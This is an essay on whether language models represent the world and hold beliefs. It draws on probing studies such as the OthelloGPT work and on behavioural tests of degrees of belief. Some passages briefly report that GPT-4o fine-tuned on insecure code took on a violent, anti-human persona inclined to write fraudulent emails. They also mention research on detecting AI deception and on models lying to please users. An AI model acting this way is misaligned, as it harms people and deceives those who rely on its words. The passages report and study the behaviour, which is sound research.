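Whether a network's internal states are about anything depends on what gives a state its content, and intuitions about Searle's Chinese room don't settle that. Besides its program, a trained network has a history in which text that people wrote about the world shaped its parameters. Searle considered the related suggestion of connecting the room to cameras, and answered that the man would receive the camera signals as more meaningless symbols. But if content depends on a state's history and its connections to things outside, the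 man could not tell from inside the room whether the symbols had content.

### Four theories of content

Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from existing theories of content and compare them with experiments on networks. Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version says that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that it become more probable. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information,

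$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z),$$

where $H(R)$ measures the uncertainty about the state $R$, and $H(R \mid z)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once one knows $z$. Suppose a feature is active for half of all texts, so that $H(R)$ is one bit. If it is active for exactly the French texts, knowing the language removes all the uncertainty and the feature carries one bit about it. If it is active for half of the French texts and half of the others, it carries none.

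Successful probes show that a network's internal states carry information, but the states of almost everything else do too. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, though the map is not about ink. Dretske's strict version of the condition also doesn't allow for false beliefs, because a state can carry the information that it is raining only if it is raining, whereas someone can believe it is raining when it is dry.

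According to causal theories, what a state is about depends on what produces it. A photograph that resembles both identical twins is of the one who was in front of the camera. Cats do not act directly on a text-only model, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations. They add that the causal link need not be direct. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both, although neither causes the other.

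This causal chain answers the objection that the activations have no connection to cats, but it doesn't show that they are about cats, since the chain also includes writers and keyboards. Jerry Fodor proposed a way to choose between causes. A painted mule can make somebody think of a zebra only because zebras do, but zebras would still do so if there were no painted mules. Someone who accepts Fodor's account would look for the same one-way dependence in a network, which a causal chain alone doesn't establish.

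Fodor also required representations to affect what the system does, and there is good evidence that networks' internal states do this. Replacing the Texas features with the California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, as one would expect if the features were about those states.

According to structural theories, a state represents something by sharing its structure, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Yetman cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, sixty examples pairing colour names with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum and the test colours from another. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had shuffled the codes at random.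 They also rotated the whole set of codes, so that every pair was new but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model then scored 36%, which it could not have done by recalling familiar pairs.

The rotated test is good evidence of structure, but it also shows why structure is not enough. If the model's arrangement of colours fits the rotated codes as well as the real ones, the arrangement alone does not determine which part is about red. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that different things can share a structure, and conclude that a full theory would have to combine the structural condition with others.

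Teleosemantic theories derive a state's content from its function. A toad's visual system enters a certain state when something small and dark moves in front of it. Natural selection preserved this mechanism because toads that had it caught more flies. The state's function is therefore to detect small, dark, moving things, and when it occurs with nothing there, it fails to perform that function and misrepresents the scene. Teleosemantics can thus explain error, which a simple appeal to information cannot.

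Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the role of natural selection. It keeps changes to the parameters that reduce prediction error, so if a feature exists because tracking French improved the predictions, tracking French is its function. Training adjustments, unlike mutations, are not random, but this makes no obvious difference to a feature's function. Even if training selects only for predicting words, some features may have the function of representing the world, because doing so may help the network predict text. Similarly, evolution selects only for leaving descendants, but the toad's state has a function that concerns its prey, because catching prey is how toads survive to breed.

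The exact function is harder to determine. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects, while others hold that it represents food. Similarly, a feature might represent the French language or only the strings of letters common in French, since tracking either would have improved the network's predictions.

Goldstein and Levinstein see strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they allow that most of these conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner partly meets some of them. They have no firm view of the octopus. It can predict what the islanders will write about the catapult, so it carries information about it, but the story leaves open whether the octopus has an internal state that mirrors the catapult's structure or one that it uses to make those predictions.

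### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of horses by responding to a watermark, which all the horse pictures in its training set had. Its activations carried information about horses, but only because horses and watermarks always appeared together. One can exclude cases like this by requiring that the system use an internal state and that this use explain why the system succeeds.

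Beckmann and Queloz apply a test of this sort to a feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature is sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge and becomes active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", references to the bridge in other languages, and photographs of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also respond to these inputs, so Templeton and colleagues checked whether this one was more specific. It was weakly active for similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco, but it reached its highest values only when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge.

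The researchers then steered the model by fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Its replies returned to the bridge whatever the topic. It had previously answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was an artificial intelligence and had none. Now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its suspension cables.

The feature affects the output in a way that fits the label, but it doesn't quite pass the test. Ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, and the result was a false statement, so the experiment does not show that the feature at its normal strength explains why the model answers questions about the bridge correctly. A more direct experiment would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model can no longer name San Francisco's orange bridge but can still name the one in Brooklyn.

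Beckmann and Queloz cite Yetman in support of this test, but Yetman rejects the link with success. If I hold my map of Toronto the wrong way round, I will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Yetman instead requires the state to cause robust behaviour, meaning behaviour related to what the state is about that persists when circumstances change slightly. This seems right, and it means the steered model's false reply is no objection, because the model's errors are all about the bridge. But the range of circumstances in which the behaviour persists then matters more, and we can learn little about that range from a single extreme setting.

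### A network trained on Othello moves

It is hard to know what a large language model has already seen, or what would count as a complete list of the things its text is about. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems by training a small transformer on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. As Freeborn emphasises, legality therefore depends on the whole position and not just on the previous move.

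The network received only lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3. It had no access to the rules or the board, and nothing in its input showed that C4 is next to B4. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it wasn't reciting stored games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but this copy's error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

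The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. The best had an error rate of about 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. These probes were themselves small networks, so they may have learned to work out the board from the list of moves. Simpler probes, which look only for a direction in the activations, had error rates above 20%.

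Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) discovered why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The simple probes had been trained to detect "black" and "white", but the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a direction that corresponds to black on one turn corresponds to white on the next. When Nanda and colleagues trained simple probes to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, the probes were right about more than 99% of squares.

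Both teams also tested whether the network uses this information. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, let the network continue, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had made no difference. A second set of tests used altered boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have taken its answers from stored games, and the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

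This network passes the stricter test more clearly than the bridge feature does. Its internal state carries information about the board, and changing that state changes the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require. This explains why the predicted moves are normally legal. The result also counts against the premise that a system cannot learn about anything absent from its data, since this network's data are lists of moves, which do not include the board.

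Bender and Koller could reply that the board is a special case, because the moves and the rules determine it exactly, while nothing in the pattern of our words determines that "coconut" refers to coconuts. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly caution that the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar, and that modelling them may not amount to modelling a physical world. They also cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of random processes with hidden states. The output leaves the hidden state uncertain, and the transformers' activations encoded the probability of each possible state. So a network can track something that its data do not determine, though these processes were also purely abstract.

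### Local rules and the same board

A later objection concerns how the Othello network works out the state of the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that it applies many rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule gives the wrong result when one of those discs was not the opponent's, but later layers usually correct the error. For about three quarters of the 1,036 local disc patterns that make a move legal in Othello, the researchers found a unit in the middle layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network has no single compact method, though they could not rule one out.

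Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short sets of rules give a good description of 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. They then switched off the units for particular patterns, excluding squares near the centre from the test. The probability of the affected move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the pattern, and in 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the units do what the rules describe, but in most positions something else also supports the move. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the state of the whole board.

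This is a good objection to saying that the network has grasped the rules of Othello as a person would state them, but a much weaker one to saying that it represents the board, because a state can be about the board however the network computed it. The untidiness may also be unavoidable. The network has eight layers and a game can last sixty moves, so it cannot replay the game one move at a time. A commenter on the report by Jennifer Lin and colleagues adds that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs on a processor as a long series of local checks.

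*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises a more damaging result from Vafa and colleagues, who studied a copy of the network trained on championship games, of which there are far fewer. Two different openings can lead to the same board, and therefore the same legal moves, but this network predicts a move after one opening that it rejects after the other. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. Its behaviour is therefore not robust in Yetman's sense, although a probe can still recover much of the board from the network. The network trained on random games does not have this problem, so the same design can represent the board reliably or poorly, depending on its training data.

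### Content without belief

Nanda and colleagues describe their intervention as changing the model's "belief state", but their evidence shows only that the network has a state that is about the board and uses it to predict moves. Many such states are not beliefs. Yetman's standard examples of representation are unconscious, such as the states the visual system uses to detect particular features of a scene, and nobody would say that a person's edge detectors believe there is an edge.

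The same content can occur in a belief, a wish or a supposition. To continue a story that begins "Suppose Paris were in Spain", a language model probably has to represent Paris as being in Spain, as a human reader does without believing it. Finding a state with the content that Paris is in France is therefore not enough to show that the model believes it. Yetman treats beliefs as a subtype of representation that must meet extra conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a system could meet every condition on content and still behave too erratically to have beliefs or desires. They consider this instability the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer.

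## Belief as a pattern in what a system does

Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability matters most for two theories on which believing something consists in a pattern of behaviour. If either theory is right, a system that behaves erratically enough has no beliefs, whatever its internal states are about. But if the system's behaviour does fit the pattern, we can show that it believes something without finding a Texas feature or anything like it.

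### Dispositions and interpretations

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and respond as if it were true. A disposition can exist without ever showing, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a version by Robert Stalnaker that defines belief and desire together. You believe that it is raining if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires in a world where it is raining and your other beliefs are true. You want to stay dry if you are disposed to act in ways that would keep you dry if your beliefs were true. Taking an umbrella therefore suggests that you believe it is raining only if you want to stay dry, since someone who wants a stick to lean on might take an umbrella in sunshine.

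Eric Schwitzgebel's version includes dispositions to reason and feel as well as to act. Someone who believes it is raining is disposed to conclude that the washing is getting wet, and to feel surprised on stepping out into sunshine. Schwitzgebel treats anything with some of these dispositions but not others as a borderline case of a believer. A language model that acted and reasoned appropriately but had no conscious experiences would be a borderline case for him, whereas Stalnaker's definition does not mention experience.

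According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes this definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. Programmers often take this stance without noticing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Gemini is confused because it thinks the project uses one package manager when it actually uses another. The programmer mentions the right one in the next prompt and expects better code.

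Dennett thinks such beliefs are real, not just figures of speech. He holds that a pattern is real if describing it takes less information than listing every detail of the thing that has it. Keeling and Street (2026) explain this in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict that it will have moved 100 squares after 400 steps without working out each of the 400 grids. The glider consists only of cells, but it is a real pattern in them. For Dennett, beliefs are real in the same way if attributing them makes a system's behaviour much easier to predict.

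The two theories are close, and neither requires a particular mechanism inside the believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that under interpretationism, and under versions of dispositionalism like Stalnaker's, an observer could notice everything relevant to belief without knowing the believer's internal structure. The believer's behaviour does have to meet a high standard. Carrying an umbrella once is little evidence of a belief that it will rain, so the pattern has to hold across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Interpretationism also requires the whole set of beliefs and desires to make sense together. An interpreter who had to assign a new belief to explain each new action would not be predicting anything.

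### Whether language models have stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text alone is enough to show what a language model believes or wants, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also point out that some models control robots. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. GPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder.

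Agents that write software provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification and believes that a certain file contains the bug. But Goldstein and Levinstein list three reasons for caution: the user supplies the agent's goals, the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its apparent goals may be a patchwork left by different stages of training and different instructions.

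Borrowed goals and a short memory do not seem to rule out belief. Employers set many of the goals that people pursue at work, and a person who forgot everything overnight would still have beliefs during the day. The patchwork is a more serious problem because it would make the agent's behaviour hard to predict from any single set of goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two answers to the worry about instability. The first treats each conversation as a separate agent. A model that plays chess on Tuesday and writes poetry on Wednesday then looks inconsistent only if we attribute both goals to a single agent. The second holds that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different answers, so some of them are lies rather than changes of belief. This second answer needs independent support, because if we can explain any contradiction as a lie, attributing beliefs to the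 model no longer helps us predict what it will do next.

Smith and colleagues explain why it is hard to choose between such accounts. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. A dog that wants food and goes to the kitchen probably believes there is food there. We can usually guess what an animal wants, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so we have to infer both its beliefs and its desires from the same behaviour. In an ordinary conversation, we also can't clearly separate what a model says from what it does. When a person says the ice is safe but walks around the pond, we judge their belief by what they did, but when a model makes two contradictory statements, we have no similar reason to treat one as better evidence of what it believes.

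### One number behind sixteen answers

An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by stating in the prompt how much the model gains or loses from each outcome. The model's choice is then some evidence of how likely it takes the outcomes to be. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder, uses this idea to test whether models behave as if they had degrees of belief.

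Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, such as that of a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no diabetes or high blood pressure, and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the cases from Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, the model read what one player could see and had to judge whether a particular opponent was a werewolf. In the social science cases, it read a description of an experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

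For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected sixteen outputs. Three were reports of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining twelve presented four levels of risk, each in three ways.

For example, one prompt asks the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease, $p$, is at least 33.3%. Another offers a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. The expected gain is

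$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1,$$

which is positive if $p$ is above one third. A third prompt states that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. If a needless screening costs one unit, not screening has an expected cost of $2p$ and screening has an expected cost of $1 - p$, so screening is better, again, if $p$ is above one third. A model that puts the probability at 40% should therefore say yes to all three prompts, and one that puts it at 25% should say no to all three. The same reasoning gives thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5% for ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to one.

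Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number for each case, $z$, could account for all sixteen outputs. They read $z$, which lies between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, that the player is a werewolf or that the first condition will come out higher. The probability of a yes on decision $j$ depends on $z$ through

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z),$$

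where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the logarithm of the odds. The fitted number $\beta_j$ has to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The larger it is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes. The switch happens where the right-hand side is zero, that is, where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$.

If $\beta_j = 3$ and $\alpha_j = \ln 8$, the switch is at $z = 1/3$. A model would then output "yes" one time in nine when its $z$ is 0.2 and eight times in nine when its $z$ is 0.5. Its numerical probability reports scatter around $z$ itself.

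These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula linking it to the outputs were complicated enough. This formula is simple and assumes that the outputs are independent of one another once $z$ is fixed. Smolin and Wilder fitted $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on some of the cases. In the held-out cases, they estimated $z$ from the three reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

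For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.80 to 0.95. This means that when a model gave different answers in two cases, the predictions ranked the two correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs ($R^2$). Both figures were much lower for weaker models, and the fit generally improved with overall ability.

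Predictions about the strongest models also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the three ways of presenting a decision and tested it on the third, then did the same with the three domains. In both tests, the ranking was still almost perfect and $R^2$ was about 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate. Letting $z$ be a pair of numbers, or making the formula more flexible, did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model. Asking the best models for a probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

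Weaker models were also inconsistent between equivalent prompts, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision under a stated threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, showed little of this inconsistency. But even the weaker models' bets rose and fell with their other answers, so Smolin and Wilder think it can be useful to say that these models have degrees of belief that do not take the form of probabilities. Similarly, a person who dislikes betting may be quite sure of something and still refuse to bet on it.

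### Probabilities that do not add up

Smolin and Wilder also cite less favourable conclusions from other researchers. Pal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models' actions do not match their stated confidence. A model that gives an event a 60% chance and then refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1, for instance, turns down an expected gain of 0.8 points for every point it would risk. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* that the probabilities models give break the rules of probability.

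Smolin and Wilder reply that people do all of this too. We state vague opinions as precise numbers, change our answers when somebody rephrases the question, and give probabilities that cannot all be right. If belief required perfect coherence, nobody would believe anything. It requires only enough coherence for beliefs to be useful in prediction, and Smolin and Wilder found a good deal of coherence in the strongest models.

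However, their test could not detect some kinds of incoherence, because all sixteen prompts ask about the same event. Suppose that a model gives a 70% probability that a player is a werewolf and, in a separate conversation, a 50% probability that she is not. These add up to 120% instead of 100%. If the model exaggerates in the same way for every player, one number per player will still predict all of its answers, and the model will do well on the test. Finding the error would require asking about the event and its opposite, or about two events separately and together. A model can therefore have high concordance and incoherent probabilities, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion could be right about a model that Smolin and Wilder's formula predicts well.

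There is good evidence that a strong model's assessment of a patient guides its different decisions about that patient. Interpretationism also requires that the model's beliefs about related matters fit together, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### The weights, the conversation and the hardware

The sixteen answers about a patient came from separate prompts, so the belief Smolin and Wilder inferred from them seems to belong to the model as a whole. But a model's answers also depend on what it wrote earlier in the conversation. To find out how much, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. They collected five different pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each, for a total of 750 answers per model in each domain.

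They then calculated what share of the variation among the answers about one case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

For instance, if one piece of reasoning led to answers around 20% and another to answers around 30%, and the answers after each had a standard deviation of 5 points, the share would be $25/(25+25) = 0.5$. The measured shares were also typically about 0.5. In another test with twenty pieces of reasoning per case, answers that followed one piece still helped predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same piece usually predicted each other better.

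The result supports attributing some beliefs to the instance, because two copies of the same model that read the same profile and reasoned differently will make predictably different decisions. It does not show that half of each belief is in the weights and half in the conversation. The figure covers only how answers about a single patient vary, and leaves out the differences between patients, which may affect answers in much the same way in every conversation. The remaining half of the variation arises among answers that follow exactly the same reasoning, so even one conversation does not fix a precise degree of belief.

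Philosophers have reached a similar view by elimination. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers avoids the dispute about real belief by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if one can interpret its behaviour as expressing them. He then asks what has these quasi-beliefs. *Where is the Mind?*, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, gives Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the trained model as the answer: it is an abstract function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations for one set of beliefs to fit.

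The hardware is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message in a conversation and another in Texas the next, while a single chip works on many people's conversations at once. Chalmers compares the situation to an online shopping basket, an example that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* takes up. Computers in several places keep track of the basket, and it contains the customer's three books even though none of those computers is the basket. Similarly, what Chalmers calls a virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whichever machines process it.

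A company can switch to another model partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, his term for a series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model does not receive the old one's activations and has to read the text again to compute its own.

They illustrate this with a rhyme from the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began writing the line, and attention carried this information forward until the line ended with "rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have had those two words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would then contain two minds in succession.

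Jonathan Birch goes further and calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion, because he thinks only the written record connects one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that when the same model rebuilds its activations on another machine, it recreates almost exactly the same states. They also calculate that in Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after the first 100 draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions in the text, each carrying a list of 128 numbers. That is more than a written record, but the number of connections does not show that they carry anything like beliefs. The rabbit example is better evidence on that point.

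Which of these views is right depends partly on what a belief is. Suppose the company changes the model after the user has mentioned her sister in Oslo. The mention is still in the text, so the new model recommends the same restaurants. An interpretationist will say the belief has survived, because attributing it to the thread predicts what happens both before and after the change. Someone who identifies the belief with an internal state will say one state has ended and a similar one has begun.

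### Actors and characters

A user can ask a chatbot to play a flat-earther, and it will argue that the horizon looks flat and that photographs from space are fakes. One could say that the model has changed its mind, is lying, or is playing a part. Smith and colleagues consider this ambiguity a serious obstacle to detecting deception, because researchers often get a model to deceive by describing a fictional situation, which the model may take as an instruction to play a role.

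An older account, associated with Murray Shanahan and colleagues, treats everything a language model writes as role-play. Training on text by countless people makes the model good at continuing in the voice of whichever character fits. The helpful assistant is one such character, though developers train the model to play it by default. This account can seem to imply that nothing in the conversation has beliefs, since the characters are fictional and the model that produces them has no opinions of its own.

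Keeling and Street resist this conclusion by comparing chatbots with a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who hates bards, and Callum plays Cadenza, a devoted bard. The Queen's hatred helps us predict what Roberta will say when Cadenza speaks out of turn. But we need not credit the Queen with a mind, because the two players' beliefs and intentions explain the whole game more simply and reliably, including why the Queen falls silent when the pizza arrives. Keeling and Street argue that we cannot explain conversations with chatbots better by appealing to a player behind the character. If so, the character itself meets Dennett's standard. They locate the character in the exchange between user and model, so it can persist even when several models take turns producing it.

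We can test whether a player behind the character better explains what the chatbot does. Suppose that, during the flat-earth conversation, the user asks for help planning a real flight from Santiago to Sydney. If the chatbot stops playing the flat-earther and gives a route that makes sense only on a round Earth, we can predict more of its behavior by treating it as an assistant playing a flat-earther than by treating it as a flat-earther. The belief that the Earth is round then belongs to the assistant, as Roberta's beliefs belong to Roberta. If the chatbot keeps treating the Earth as flat even when it matters to the user, we predict better by treating it as the character. This test is harder to apply to the assistant itself, because it is less clear what would count as the model stepping out of that role.

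Evidence from inside models suggests that some characters are more than temporary performances. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to express violent and anti-human views on unrelated subjects, while a version trained on secure code did not. Other teams found directions in the activations that produce or suppress this change. The training seems to have moved the model towards a malicious character it could already play. In another experiment, a direction that tracked how much the model favoured a task was strongly active for creative writing when the model played its usual assistant character, and for writing fraudulent emails when it played the malicious one.

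Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of this kind, which researchers can recognise across conversations. They propose that the believer may be a persona, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. This would explain how a chatbot could have consistent opinions for an hour and then, after a cleverly worded prompt, behave like somebody else. The proposal fits beliefs about ordinary facts less well. If a model says that Lima is the capital of Peru whether it is playing an assistant, a pirate or a villain, we have no reason to attribute three beliefs to three believers. An interpretationist can attribute that belief to the model, the assessment of a particular patient to the instance, and the hostility to a persona, according to how widely each helps predict behaviour.

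### Predicting a belief and having one

Some philosophers, including DeVita in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, object that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. A short program could pass Smolin and Wilder's test on the medical cases. It would calculate the probability of kidney disease from the patient's age and other details, print the number on request, and compare it with whatever threshold the prompt implied. A single number would then predict all sixteen outputs almost perfectly, but few people would say the program believes the patient is ill. Three such programs, one for each domain, could even pass the transfer tests if they used the same rule for applying thresholds.

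Dennett rules out simple cases by requiring that attributing beliefs to a system predict its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or as an artefact built to do a certain job. This excludes thermometers and the short program, because anyone who has the program's formula can predict its outputs exactly without mentioning belief. Nobody has a comparably short formula for a large language model. But Dennett's test still requires a belief to do more than fit one narrow set of decisions. If a model believes that a patient is probably ill, this should also affect the letter it drafts to the patient's doctor, the tests it suggests next and the advice it gives a worried relative. Smolin and Wilder use prompts that each call for a single decision, and they name longer tasks as the next thing to study.

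A more basic objection is that even perfect prediction would only be evidence of belief, just as a rash can be an excellent sign of measles without being the infection itself. On this view, a belief is whatever inside the system produces the pattern of behaviour, and something other than a belief, such as an enormous table of stored replies, might produce the same pattern. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Schwitzgebel's 2011 estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold some version of the view that beliefs are internal representations.

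The interpretationist replies that the comparison with measles assumes what it is meant to prove. Doctors can identify the virus without looking at the rash, but we have no way to identify a belief without looking at what someone says and does. People knew what their neighbours believed long before anyone had heard of neurons. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. Imagine a woman who says that her train leaves at nine, sets her alarm for eight, hurries when she is late and is annoyed to find the platform empty. Someone who thinks that beliefs are internal representations has to accept that a neuroscientist could in principle examine her brain and discover that she never believed the train left at nine. An interpretationist would say that the neuroscientist had learned something surprising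 about how her brain works but nothing about what she believed.

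## Belief as a state inside the network

If a belief is an internal state, a system could behave like a believer without believing anything. According to one well-known argument, language models must be like this. Training adjusts a model to predict text, and text contains fiction, guesses and lies as well as truths. On this view, distinguishing true sentences from false ones would not help the model predict text, so nothing inside it tracks the difference.

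*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) discusses two versions of this argument. Emily Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that puts words together according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does. Someone who says that Wikipedia knows Burundi is south of Rwanda is speaking figuratively.

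### Why a text predictor might track the truth

The premise about training leaves out the later stages. For many models, these include problems whose answers a program can check, so training also rewards correct answers. This does not refute Shanahan's claim, which is about a "bare-bones" model that only predicts sequences.

The premise about text is true, since a likely sentence can be false, but a model that can tell what is true can still use that to predict text. The most likely total at the bottom of a till receipt is usually the correct one, so a model that can add will predict it better than one that can't. In a flat-earther's blog post the most likely claim is often false, but a model that can tell what is true and who is writing can use both to predict what comes next.

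Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the conclusion does not follow from these premises. The training objective does not determine how a model meets it, and tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. They make the same comparison with natural selection as Goldstein and Levinstein, who also reject the argument.

This reply shows only that a model might track the truth. It might do nearly as well by tracking what people usually say. Common opinion is right about the capital of Peru, but less reliable on how many senses we have. We have to look inside a model to find out which of these it tracks, if either.

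### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Representationalism is the view that a belief is an internal state with a content and the right causal role. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes lasting beliefs from passing judgements. You believe that Paris is the capital of France even when you are asleep, and a network would hold a belief of this kind in its weights. A judgement occurs when you actively judge that something is so, and in a network it would occur in the activations. Most of the experiments below read activations, so they look for judgements that a model makes while it processes a sentence.

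In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to determine the output. They set four conditions on such an internal state, each of which it can meet to varying degrees. They doubted that a model's behaviour would reveal stable beliefs, partly because nobody can pay a model for winning a bet. However, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* has since found fairly consistent choices when the prompt merely states the stakes.

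The accuracy condition requires the state to be mostly right where we would expect the model to be right. A network trained on a consistent encyclopedia of an invented world might tag the encyclopedia's claims as true and rely on them in everything it writes. Its state would fail only the accuracy condition, yet it seems natural to say that the network has false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence might be more appealing philosophically, but they chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform well. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining. Accuracy is therefore better understood as a way to find a model's beliefs than as a requirement for having them.

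A state can be accurate about simple sentences and still lack coherence. It might mark "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true but mark the sentence that joins them with "and" as false. A coherent state would also mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, because they describe the same scene.

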